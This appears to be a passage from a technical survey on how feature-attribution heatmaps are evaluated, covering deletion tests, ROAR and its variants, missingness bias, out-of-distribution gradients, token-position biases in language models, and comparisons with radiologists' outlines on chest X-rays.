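Evaluators usually compare attribution scores with the classifier's output by running a deletion test. They rank an image's pixels by score, replace the highest-scoring ones with black or an average colour, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They treat a steep fall as evidence for the method. In an insertion test, they start from a blank image, add the highest-scoring regions first, and look for a fast rise in that probability. Both tests give the classifier images with parts missing, which are rare in its training data.

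### A fall without a loss of information

Suppose every X-ray in the training data has a white frame. Let a be 1 if a patch of lung looks diseased and 0 if it looks healthy, and let b be the brightness of the frame, which is 1 in every training image. Training cannot distinguish the weight of a constant feature from the bias, so two training runs might produce

f = 4a + 3b − 5 and g = 4a − 2

The two classifiers give the same output on every X-ray with a frame: 2 for a diseased lung and −2 for a healthy one. They differ only when someone deletes the frame. For a diseased lung, the logits are:

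| Classifier | Intact | Frame blacked out | Lung patch blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| g | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The frame is the same in all X-rays, so it carries no information about anyone's health, but blacking it out makes f miss the disease. The fall of 3 comes from giving f an X-ray without a frame. A heatmap that highlights only the frame would therefore get three-quarters as much credit from a deletion test on f as one that highlights only the lung.

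The fall still shows how f behaves without the frame. If a new scanner leaves out the frame, f will miss diseased lungs and g will not. The test correctly measures the response to deletion, but that response does not measure how much evidence the frame supplied.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images, since the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

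Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), includes this step. They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train five new networks from scratch on the altered images. A good ranking should leave the new networks with low accuracy. ROAR would give the right result in the X-ray example, since a new classifier would do perfectly without the frame and could only guess without the lung patch.

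The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes. With intact photographs it was 84.5%.

| Ranking of the pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
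| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Removing the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients scored highest reduced accuracy by less than 4 points, whereas removing 90% at random reduced it by 16. The results on ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs were similar. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, but guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

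Part of this failure comes from ranking pixels by signed score, which meant that the pixels that counted most strongly against the class were removed last. With squared scores, the basic methods did slightly better than the random ranking. Integrated gradients was also at a disadvantage because it measured scores relative to a black image, while the test replaced pixels with the average colour.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, but could not explain why they worked so well.

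### A test of a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining means testing a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. DiffROAR also uses retraining, so it has the same limitation.

In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first, but removing x₁ and retraining does not lower accuracy, because the new model can use x₂. ROAR therefore scores the faithful ranking as worthless. Hooker and colleagues reply that if more features are removed, accuracy will drop sharply once all the copies are gone. That drop shows that the features were redundant, but not which copy the original model used.

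They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal. The worst possible ranking removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and with retraining it held until the four informative features began to disappear. They take this as evidence that deletion without retraining is misleading. But their formula adds the same random disturbance, in different strengths, to all 16 features. The 12 "uninformative" features are therefore suppressors, which carry no signal but help the model cancel the disturbance, and deleting them removes information the original model relied on. The retrained model doesn't need them because it can separate signal from disturbance using the remaining four.

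ROAR is also poorly suited to studying rare features. If a marker appears in 1 photograph in 1,000, removing it directly affects at most 0.1% of the predictions. That is less than the variation in ImageNet accuracy between training runs, which was about 0.13 points around an accuracy of 63.5%. A method could therefore greatly exaggerate the marker's importance, or miss it altogether, without a visible change in its ROAR result.

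### What the shape of a hole gives away

Replacing pixels with a fixed colour can also add information, because a retrained network can learn from the positions of the replaced pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises this as a flaw in ROAR.

ROAR's result can depend on the value that replaces the removed pixels. Suppose images have two pixels, with class A always (1, 0) and class B always (0, 1), and a method correctly gives its highest score to the pixel that is on. If both classes are equally common, the average value of each pixel is ½. ROAR replaces the top-scoring pixel with this average, so the images become (½, 0) and (0, ½). A network retrained on them can still classify every image by the position of the grey pixel, so the method gets the worst possible result. If the replacement value were 0, both images would be (0, 0), the network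 could only guess, and the same scores would get the best possible result. Similarly, if a heatmap traces a bird in a photograph precisely, replacing the highlighted pixels may leave a bird-shaped patch that still reveals the class.

Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed Remove and Debias (ROAD), a variant of ROAR that fills in the removed pixels differently to reduce the leak. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, then found that both tests are also biased toward blurry heatmaps.

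Their simplest comparison uses no attribution method. From photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained the classifier.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, single pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither pattern contains any information about the network, yet the rectangle looks like a far better explanation. A likely reason is that nearby pixels show roughly what a single missing pixel was, but not what was in the middle of a large hole.

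Song and colleagues next blurred heatmaps from a range of methods, using three image datasets and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Before any blurring, variation between neighbouring pixels of the removal mask accounted for 82 to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on small photographs, where smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought them level with Grad-CAM. Smoothness may also partly explain why the methods that removed whole objects did so well in the original ROAR study.

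Song and colleagues correctly argue that blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the heatmap. But blurring can make the existing information easier to use, just as averaging ten noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature without adding information. Some of the 76 improvements may therefore reflect better rankings. The rectangles are stronger evidence of a flaw in the test because they contain no information about the network.

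### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to deletion tests is too weak. They point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall in confidence. Their concern is what determined the size of the fall. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, the model's output also depends on its random starting weights and on settings that its developers chose for other reasons.

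Their example is a text model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, an evaluator replaces it with the placeholder for a hidden word and measures how far the predicted probability drops. The placeholder never occurs in the sentiment data, so those data do not determine the model's output for it. Suppose the models from two training runs give "superb" a 98% probability of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 90% and the other gives it 15%. The score for "superb" is then 0.08 in the first model and 0.83 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

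The model behaves here much like f and g do when the X-ray frame is missing. Off-distribution inputs also affect methods that do not remove features. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the input with a reference input that may itself be off-distribution.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text in two datasets: SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which contains film reviews. They trained ten copies of each model and measured accuracy after removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with a placeholder or made the network ignore the words' positions. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 10 points more.

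Filling the gaps with words to which a language model assigned high probability regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best option. These sentences were probably not the strangest, though. A plausible replacement can change the meaning, for instance by turning "a gripping film" into "a dull film", so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the altered text is.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second version of every training example, with the same label but only 5 to 50% of its words. This raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between the ways of deleting words. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average.

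Counterfactual training also changed the measured quality of explanations. The table compares ordinary models with counterfactually trained ones. Comprehensiveness is the number of percentage points by which the model's confidence falls when the highest-ranked words are removed, so a higher value is better. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

| Method | SNLI: ordinary, retrained | BoolQ: ordinary, retrained |
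|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 34.0, 43.2 | 16.8, 12.2 |
| LIME | 82.2, 75.3 | 52.0, 36.3 |
| Random search | 87.4, 84.6 | 55.8, 31.6 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best result. It beat integrated gradients on all five datasets in the main comparison, but it had the advantage of being scored on the same measure it used to choose its answer. Most of the values fell after Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary models' erratic outputs on shortened texts, which make it easy to find words whose removal moves the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They advise against preferring ordinary models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain.

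The experiments show that models react less erratically after Counterfactual Training. They do not directly measure how much a word's score varies with the random seed, which is central to the argument, and Hase and colleagues concede that their remedy is not guaranteed to remove the seed's influence.

### When blank patches look healthy

Blanking part of an input can shift a classifier's predictions in a consistent direction. In the X-ray example, blacking out the frame lowers f by 3 for every patient, which pushes all of them towards "healthy". Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias in 2022. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly detected a tumour in an intact brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.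 LIME and SHAP compute their scores from such altered inputs, so the bias can affect the scores as well as the tests of them.

The measure of missingness bias compares how often the classifier chooses each class. If p_c is the share of intact inputs that it assigns to class c, and q_c the share after random blanking, then

missingness bias = Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

where the sum runs over all classes. The result is 0 if the shares stay the same. For two classes that start out equally common, a value of 0.17 means that they have moved to about 78% and 22%.

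This measure can also penalise sensible predictions. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and a test blacks out each scan entirely. The best guess for every patient is then "healthy", which gives a missingness bias of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. A classifier that chose classes at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score of 0.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without touching the network. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z of a blanked input and computes

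corrected logits = W·z + b

MCal chooses the matrix W and the constants b so that the corrected prediction for a blanked input matches the network's prediction for the intact input. For the classifier f with its frame blacked out, the right correction is to add 3. MCal usually fits a separate correction for each share of blanked features, because the bias varies with that share.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. On one of the image datasets the average missingness bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009, and on one of the tabular datasets from 0.102 to 0.00002. Fitting a correction took a few seconds and did not reduce accuracy on intact inputs. Retraining the network on blanked inputs worked better on the brain scans, where it brought the bias down to 0.0007. The comparison with retraining gave MCal an advantage, because it used several specialised corrections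 against one retrained network. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

The correction is attractive mainly because it is small, but it relies on the distortion depending only on the logits. If two scans have the same logits after blanking, but blanking lowered the "tumour" logit by 3 in one and by 1 in the other, no choice of W and b can repair both. Sridhar and colleagues describe the bias as often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs, but say it may be harder to remove in some kinds of model.

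They also claim that the fitting always reaches the same optimal solution. The problem is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions, but its optimal solution is not unique because adding the same function of z to every corrected logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's example. Two equally good corrections could therefore give different attribution scores for a logit, though not for a probability.

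The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP did better after correction in a test that keeps only the highest-scoring patches and measures the loss of confidence. But MCal trains the model to repeat its original prediction when patches are missing, which should reduce that loss for almost any ranking of the patches. LIME also gave less weight to patches at the border of the scans, where tumours are unlikely. This may make the explanations more useful to a doctor, but the new scores describe the corrected model, so they don't show how the uncorrected classifier reacts to a missing border.

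### Whether an unstable heatmap is the method's fault

In another family of tests, researchers alter the input slightly instead of deleting parts of it, and count a method as robust if its scores hardly change. But scores should change if the network's answer does, and Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that a method can fail such tests because the network itself is unstable. For one image, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

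They therefore compare only inputs that the network itself treats as similar. An altered image x̃ counts as similar to x if it is close to x and its logit for the predicted class differs from that of x by no more than δ. Their measure is the average distance between the two sets of scores,

OSR(x) = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖

where g(x) is the list of scores for x, and a smaller value means a more robust method. To find suitable images, they train a generative adversarial network for each x, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from the original.

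One test of the new measure compared well-trained networks with networks that had seen the training data only once or twice. On small photographs, the well-trained network was 83.9% accurate and the other was 56.9% accurate. An older measure of robustness ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both.

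A measure that captures a property of the methods should rank them stably, but a stable ranking does not prove that the measure captures the right property. Two inputs can have the same logit for different reasons. With f = x₁ + x₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, and the correct contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. A method that reports these contributions counts as less robust than one that always returns (½, ½). The formula also depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing every score by ten makes a method look ten times as robust.

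Their own results suggest this problem. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, below the less robust integrated gradients and gradient times input. Fidelity here is the correlation between the total attribution score of a random group of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are replaced with reference values. On handwritten digits, each group contained half of the image's pixels, so the robustness check depends on a deletion test that uses very unusual inputs.

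### Explanations of images that are already unfamiliar

An input may be off-distribution even before any features are removed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of image regions. They tried these methods on a collection of bird photographs, then on other birds, non-animal objects, and distorted versions of the original photographs.

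The paper's method adds random noise to the network's weights and checks whether the resulting gradients are unusually large or small compared with those for the training data. It then gives priority to regions for which the network's uncertainty appears lower. The table gives the average class probability during insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better) for one way of dividing the images into regions.

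| Test images | Insertion: existing, new method | Deletion: existing, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Original birds | 0.725, 0.737 | 0.027, 0.027 |
| Other birds | 0.523, 0.556 | 0.017, 0.016 |
| Objects, no animals | 0.311, 0.349 | 0.026, 0.026 |
| Distorted birds | 0.368, 0.380 | 0.018, 0.017 |

Gupta and colleagues say that the existing methods' scores drop by up to 40% on unfamiliar images, but their own results include larger drops. The insertion score falls by 57% between the original birds and the objects, and by 81% when the images are divided another way.

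They conclude that the explanations become unreliable. However, the deletion scores in this table were slightly better on all three sets of unfamiliar images than on the original birds. Both tests record the class probability, so a network that starts out less confident will tend to score lower on both, even if the ranking of the regions is just as good. Dividing each result by the probability for the intact image would help show whether the scores changed because the explanations got worse or because the network was less confident.

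The new method narrowed the insertion gap between the original birds and the objects by only about 6%. In a second experiment on object detection, it improved insertion in every case but made deletion worse in most. It also relies on gradient size to indicate uncertainty, which is questionable for a network that is confidently wrong.

### What each remedy assumes

Evaluators can bring altered inputs closer to the training data by filling the gaps with realistic content, or developers can add altered inputs to the training data. MCal instead changes only the output, so the blanked input remains as unusual as before.

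| Remedy | Are altered inputs closer to the training data? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps with generated content | Yes, if the generator is good | The generator's guesses are right and add no new evidence |
| ROAR | Yes, for the new networks | The new networks rely on the same features as the original |
| Counterfactual Training | Yes, for deletions like those in training | The developers will use the retrained model |
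| Make the network skip missing parts | Not necessarily | The network copes with parts it has never had to skip |
| MCal | No | A simple correction of the logits undoes the distortion |

Built-in support for missing values doesn't always prevent missingness bias. XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data, accepts empty entries, but its missingness bias was larger with empty entries than with average values on two of the three tabular datasets that Sridhar and colleagues tested. Replacing removed features with generated content can, like the conditional Shapley value, lead to credit for a feature that the model ignores.

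The choice of fill matters even more for a rare or novel feature, because removing the feature can make the input less unusual. If an evaluator blacks out an unfamiliar watermark, an unfamiliar black shape replaces it, and the change in the logit reflects both the loss of the watermark and the addition of the shape. Filling the area with ordinary background would compare the watermarked photograph with a normal one. The cat and dog experiment needed no generator for this, because the researchers had every photograph without its watermark.

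## Trained systems in use and the people who read their heatmaps

A hospital rarely has a copy of an X-ray without its marker, so it usually can't repeat the cat and dog experiment on its own classifier. Some of the X-rays it runs through the classifier will be off-distribution, for instance because they come from a new scanner or show a disease that the network has no class for. The network still assigns each of these X-rays to one of its classes, and the attribution method still gives every pixel a score.

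### Slopes on unfamiliar images

*GAIA* (2023) reports that heatmaps of such images often look meaningless, and proposes using this to detect unfamiliar images. The detector, also called GAIA, uses the slopes that Grad-CAM averages, which are taken with respect to the network's internal maps Aₖ, rather than the finished heatmaps.

One version, GAIA-Z, counts the slopes that are not zero. For each map it computes

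density of map k = (positions where ∂f/∂Aₖ ≠ 0) / (all positions)

where f is the logit of the predicted class. It then squares the densities, adds them up over all maps and layers, and takes the square root. Unfamiliar images have fewer zero slopes, so a high result marks an image as unfamiliar.

The other version, GAIA-A, uses average slopes. It splits the path from an internal map to the output at the network's last map:

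abnormality of map k = |average of ∂A_last/∂Aₖ| / √|average of ∂S/∂A_last|

Here S is the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities. GAIA-A combines the maps in the same way as GAIA-Z.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best competing detector |
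|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 29.1 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 38.6 | 36.3 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.9 | 37.4 | 32.2 |

GAIA does very well on the small CIFAR photographs, but another method, ASH, beats it on ImageNet, and GAIA works poorly on transformers. Its performance also depends on how much the images differ from the training images. With a WideResNet40 trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z let through 15% of house numbers but 87% of the photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which are much more like the training images.

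These results show that slopes inside a network differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, but not that the slopes are wrong. In the two-input network from the first section, the slope for x₁ is 0 at the ordinary input (1, 2) and 1 at the extreme input (8, 2), because the extreme value switches on a unit. The density of non-zero slopes rises from a half to one, yet both gradients are correct. *GAIA* argues that unfamiliar images get too many non-zero scores. It bases this on a proof that a feature scores zero if its slope is zero throughout the analysis. But GAIA-Z only counts slopes that are zero at one input, and a feature with a zero slope there can still get a high score from integrated gradients.

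The difference is also smaller in layers closer to the pixels. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 87 when it used the network's last block of layers and 50, the same as guessing, when it used the first. A pixel heatmap of an unfamiliar image may therefore not look abnormal.

### Larger or smaller gradients

Whether gradients are larger on unfamiliar inputs depends on which function one differentiates and with respect to what.

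| Function | Differentiated with respect to | On unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the predicted class | Internal maps | Fewer zero slopes (GAIA-Z) |
| Last internal map | Earlier internal maps | Larger averages (GAIA-A) |
| Sum of log probabilities | Last internal map | Smaller averages (GAIA-A) |
| Logit of the predicted class | Features of the last block | Larger and more scattered (Gu and colleagues) |

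The averages in the third row are smaller because networks tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, which shrinks the gradient of the sum of log probabilities. With C classes, the slope of this sum with respect to the logit of class j is 1 − C·pⱼ. If there are ten classes and the network is certain, the slope is −9 for the predicted class and 1 for each of the others. If the network assigns all ten the same probability, every slope is 0.

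The last row comes from *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025), which plots a ResNet-50's features for CIFAR-10 photographs and for unfamiliar house numbers, with an arrow for the gradient at each image. The arrows for the house numbers look longer and point in more directions. This is weak evidence, because the plot is a two-dimensional picture of a space with far more dimensions. It is also unclear what the plot can show, because in a standard ResNet-50 only averaging and a linear layer follow the last block. If the features are that block's output, the slopes of a class's logit are fixed weights, and all images assigned to that class have the same gradient, familiar or not.

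Gu and colleagues' detector provides better evidence. It sets the 5% of features with the largest slopes to zero, estimates the new logits, and checks whether they are still high. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the check accepted 26.6% of unfamiliar images as familiar when applied to the unaltered logits, and 7.9% after the zeroing. On CIFAR-100 the figure fell from 68.5% to 23.2%. They infer that high logits on unfamiliar images often rest on a few sensitive features, while those on familiar images rest on a broader set of features.

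The gradient times input scores of a set of features add up to an estimate of how much a logit falls when those features are set to zero. The estimate is exact if only a linear layer follows the features. High scores for a few features of an unfamiliar image can therefore accurately reflect a network response that is concentrated on those features.

Neither detector uses gradients with respect to pixels, and other detectors, such as GradNorm, use gradients with respect to the network's weights. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* compares pixel heatmaps of 190 pictures of clothing from a network trained on clothing with heatmaps of the same pictures from networks trained on other things. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the clothing network's heatmaps and those of the other networks, followed by the rank correlation of their scores.

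| Method | Compared with a digit network | Compared with an ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70, 0.00 | 0.57, 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.00 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.77, 0.01 | 0.64, 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.51 | 0.80, 0.25 |

Heatmaps from different methods look alike even though most methods rank the pixels in unrelated orders. Given an image of a shirt, a network trained only on digits still produces a heatmap with a plausible outline of the shirt. A reader can't tell from the outline that the network was never trained to recognize shirts.

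Woerl and colleagues found large differences even between networks trained on the same photographs, so we can't tell from the low correlations how much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity.

### Full stops, commas and first positions

Rare features are easier to define in text than in photographs, because one can count words. Language models split a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and attribution methods score each token.

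Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods assign higher scores to certain tokens or positions even when nothing in the text is informative. They generated sequences of 20 tokens in random order and gave them random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another contained the tokens "table", "the" and full stops, and a third contained various punctuation marks. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 sequences. As intended, the models did no better than chance at labelling new sequences.

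For each test sequence, they recorded the highest-scoring token. If there were no preference, each position and each token should score highest equally often. They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows the results for full stops and commas.

| Method | Position: BERT, ModernBERT | Token: BERT, ModernBERT |
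|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.06, 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.02, 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.02, 0.05 |

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token of the sequence, whichever punctuation mark it was. Integrated gradients had a weaker position preference but ranked full stops first more often than commas. This token preference was mild. Its distance of 0.10 means that the full stop ranked first in a little over six sequences out of ten. Across the three datasets, position preferences were usually weaker with ModernBERT, while token preferences were usually weaker with BERT.

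Full stops, commas and "the" are among the most common tokens in English, so a token doesn't have to be rare to get an undeserved high score. This is some evidence against a general preference for rare tokens, but not strong evidence, because a preference for one common punctuation mark over another doesn't show how either would score against a rare word. Kamp and colleagues did not vary how often the tokens occurred.

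Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences to the methods, since neither tokens nor positions carried information about the labels, but the model may also contribute. A model trained on random labels still computes some function of the text, and that function may respond more to the first token than to the tenth. Kamp and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues in which language models attend strongly to the first tokens regardless of their meaning. A large gradient at the first position could then correctly reflect what the model computes.

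Their check of faithfulness can't settle this. They removed the top-scoring token and found that the probability of the labelled class changed by at most about 0.01 on average. But the labels were random, so large changes could cancel out. If removing a token always raised the probability of class 1 by 0.3, the change would count as +0.3 for half of the sequences and −0.3 for the other half, and the average would be 0.

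Kamp and colleagues also report that the method that differs most from the others tends to be the most biased, and suggest that an unusual explanation may be more likely to be unreliable. The finding partly follows from arithmetic, because if most methods have almost no preference, any method with a strong preference will be far from both the others and the neutral distribution.

In a second experiment, the models had a learnable task, which was to identify texts about cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, and either all of them described a cause and effect or none did. Each set of three appeared in all six possible orders. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. Because every sentence appeared equally often in each position, the top score should have fallen equally often on the first, middle and last sentences. With BERT, it fell slightly more often on the last, especially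 in texts that didn't describe cause and effect. LIME mostly picked verbs such as "produce" and "weaken" for BERT, while integrated gradients picked a mixture for ModernBERT that included punctuation and words like "the".

How a word's frequency affects its score is a separate question, and the formulas give only a partial answer. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers e, and gradient times input gives the token the score

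Σ e_d · ∂f/∂e_d

where the sum runs over the entries of the list. Frequency does not appear here, but training may give rare words larger numbers or steeper slopes. To test this, one could take rare and common words that change the output equally when replaced, and compare their scores.

### Heatmaps and radiologists

In medicine, experts can at least mark where the disease is. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and three others then outlined them independently. Researchers used the first group's outlines as the reference and compared both the second group's outlines and the heatmaps of seven attribution methods against it. They measured intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and the hit rate, which is how often the highest-scoring point lies inside the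 finding.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its intersection over union was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the two measures were 76% and 66% lower. Grad-CAM outlined atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) better than the radiologists did.

The heatmaps were least accurate for small findings and those with long or irregular shapes, as one would expect from a method that produces coarse maps. If a lesion covers 1% of an X-ray and the heatmap highlights a surrounding region that covers 6%, the intersection over union is 0.17, even though the heatmap marks the right place.

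The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is more surprising. The network detected them with an AUROC of 97, yet Grad-CAM's highest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Metal devices are bright and have sharp edges, so this counts against the idea that salient features attract high scores from every method. The misses have at least two possible explanations. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to follow a thin wire, or the network may recognise these patients by something other than the device. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the radiologists marked where the device was, not what the network used.

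Lung lesions were also among the rarest findings in the test set, with 50 positive cases. Because they were small, their poor result doesn't show that rarity makes heatmaps worse. The result also concerns rare diagnoses, not rare features that a method might overweight.

Grad-CAM's outlines were better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings. But trusting only the heatmaps of confident predictions would be a poor safeguard for clinicians against unfamiliar X-rays, because networks can be confident about those too.

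### Looking for odd groups of heatmaps

A developer with thousands of heatmaps can't study each one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the study of the horse watermark, automatically measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is and groups similar ones. A person then looks at any small group far from the rest, since it may contain images that the network classifies for an unusual reason.

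SpRAy works best if the artefact is always in the same place. If two heatmaps each highlight only a ruler, one on the left of the image and one on the right, they share no highlighted pixels, so their similarity is 0 and SpRAy will not group them. Anders and colleagues therefore applied the same procedure to LRP scores in the network's inner layers, where a unit may respond to a ruler anywhere in the image. A later method, PCX, looks for the typical patterns of these inner scores instead of the outliers.

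In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tried these methods on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Some artefacts were already in the data, and the team planted others. For the skin photographs, grouping the heatmaps revealed a planted black circle that imitates the view through a microscope. Photographs with rulers were scattered across the plot, but formed a group when the team used the inner scores.

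Searching for outliers is better suited to rare artefacts than to common ones, because it can miss an artefact that appears in most images of a class. If most images of a disease carry a timestamp, the typical heatmap highlights the timestamp, and the clean images look odd. Pahde and colleagues found that their planted timestamp did not stand out clearly as an outlier, and they recommend PCX for such cases.

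But an odd group of heatmaps is only grounds for suspicion. Pahde and colleagues point out that it may reflect valid medical reasoning that the network seldom uses, such as reasoning based on a sign that few patients have. The attribution method may also have created the group. In the cat and dog experiment, a watermark got high attribution scores even in networks trained without it, so a rare mark could produce a group of similar heatmaps even if the network had learned nothing from it.

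The developer can test this by copying the artefact onto other images and recording the network's output. Pahde and colleagues did so with their planted artefacts. Accuracy fell from 87% to 28% on skin photographs with the black circle, from 97% to 62% on digestive tract images with the timestamp, and from 81% to 44% on brightened X-rays. They then corrected the networks in several ways and repeated the test. The table shows the results for the timestamp.

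| Network | Accuracy, no timestamp | Accuracy, timestamp on all classes | Share of LRP scores on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 62% | 51% |
| Retrained with a penalty on pixel gradients (RRR) | 97% | 82% | 45% |
| Retrained with a penalty on inner gradients (RR-ClArC) | 97% | 96% | 34% |
| Artefact removed from inner layers when present (rP-ClArC) | 97% | 92% | 19% |

RR-ClArC almost completely stopped the timestamp from causing errors, yet the timestamp still received a third of the scores. Anyone who judged by the heatmaps would prefer rP-ClArC and might conclude that the RR-ClArC network still depended on the timestamp. The scores may be faithful to the logits, but they are a poor measure of the errors the timestamp causes.

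Like deletion, copying an artefact onto an image can lower accuracy just because the altered image is unfamiliar or has lost something important. Recording which class the network switches to helps because, if the network relies on the timestamp, its errors should move towards the class that had timestamps in training.

### When nobody knows what the model uses

Without such a test, we can't tell from a heatmap of a system in use whether an error comes from the attribution method or the model. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, faced this problem with systems that look for defects in products and fraud in accounts. Experts had marked the features that revealed each anomaly. Tritscher and colleagues used only accurate detectors, because a mismatch between the attribution scores and the experts' marks could otherwise come from a poor model.

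A detector could be accurate and still reach its decisions in unsound ways. Other researchers had already shown that some accurate defect detectors relied on accidental cues. For the fraud data, Tritscher and colleagues rejected the best detector because it reached its decisions erratically, and used the second best.

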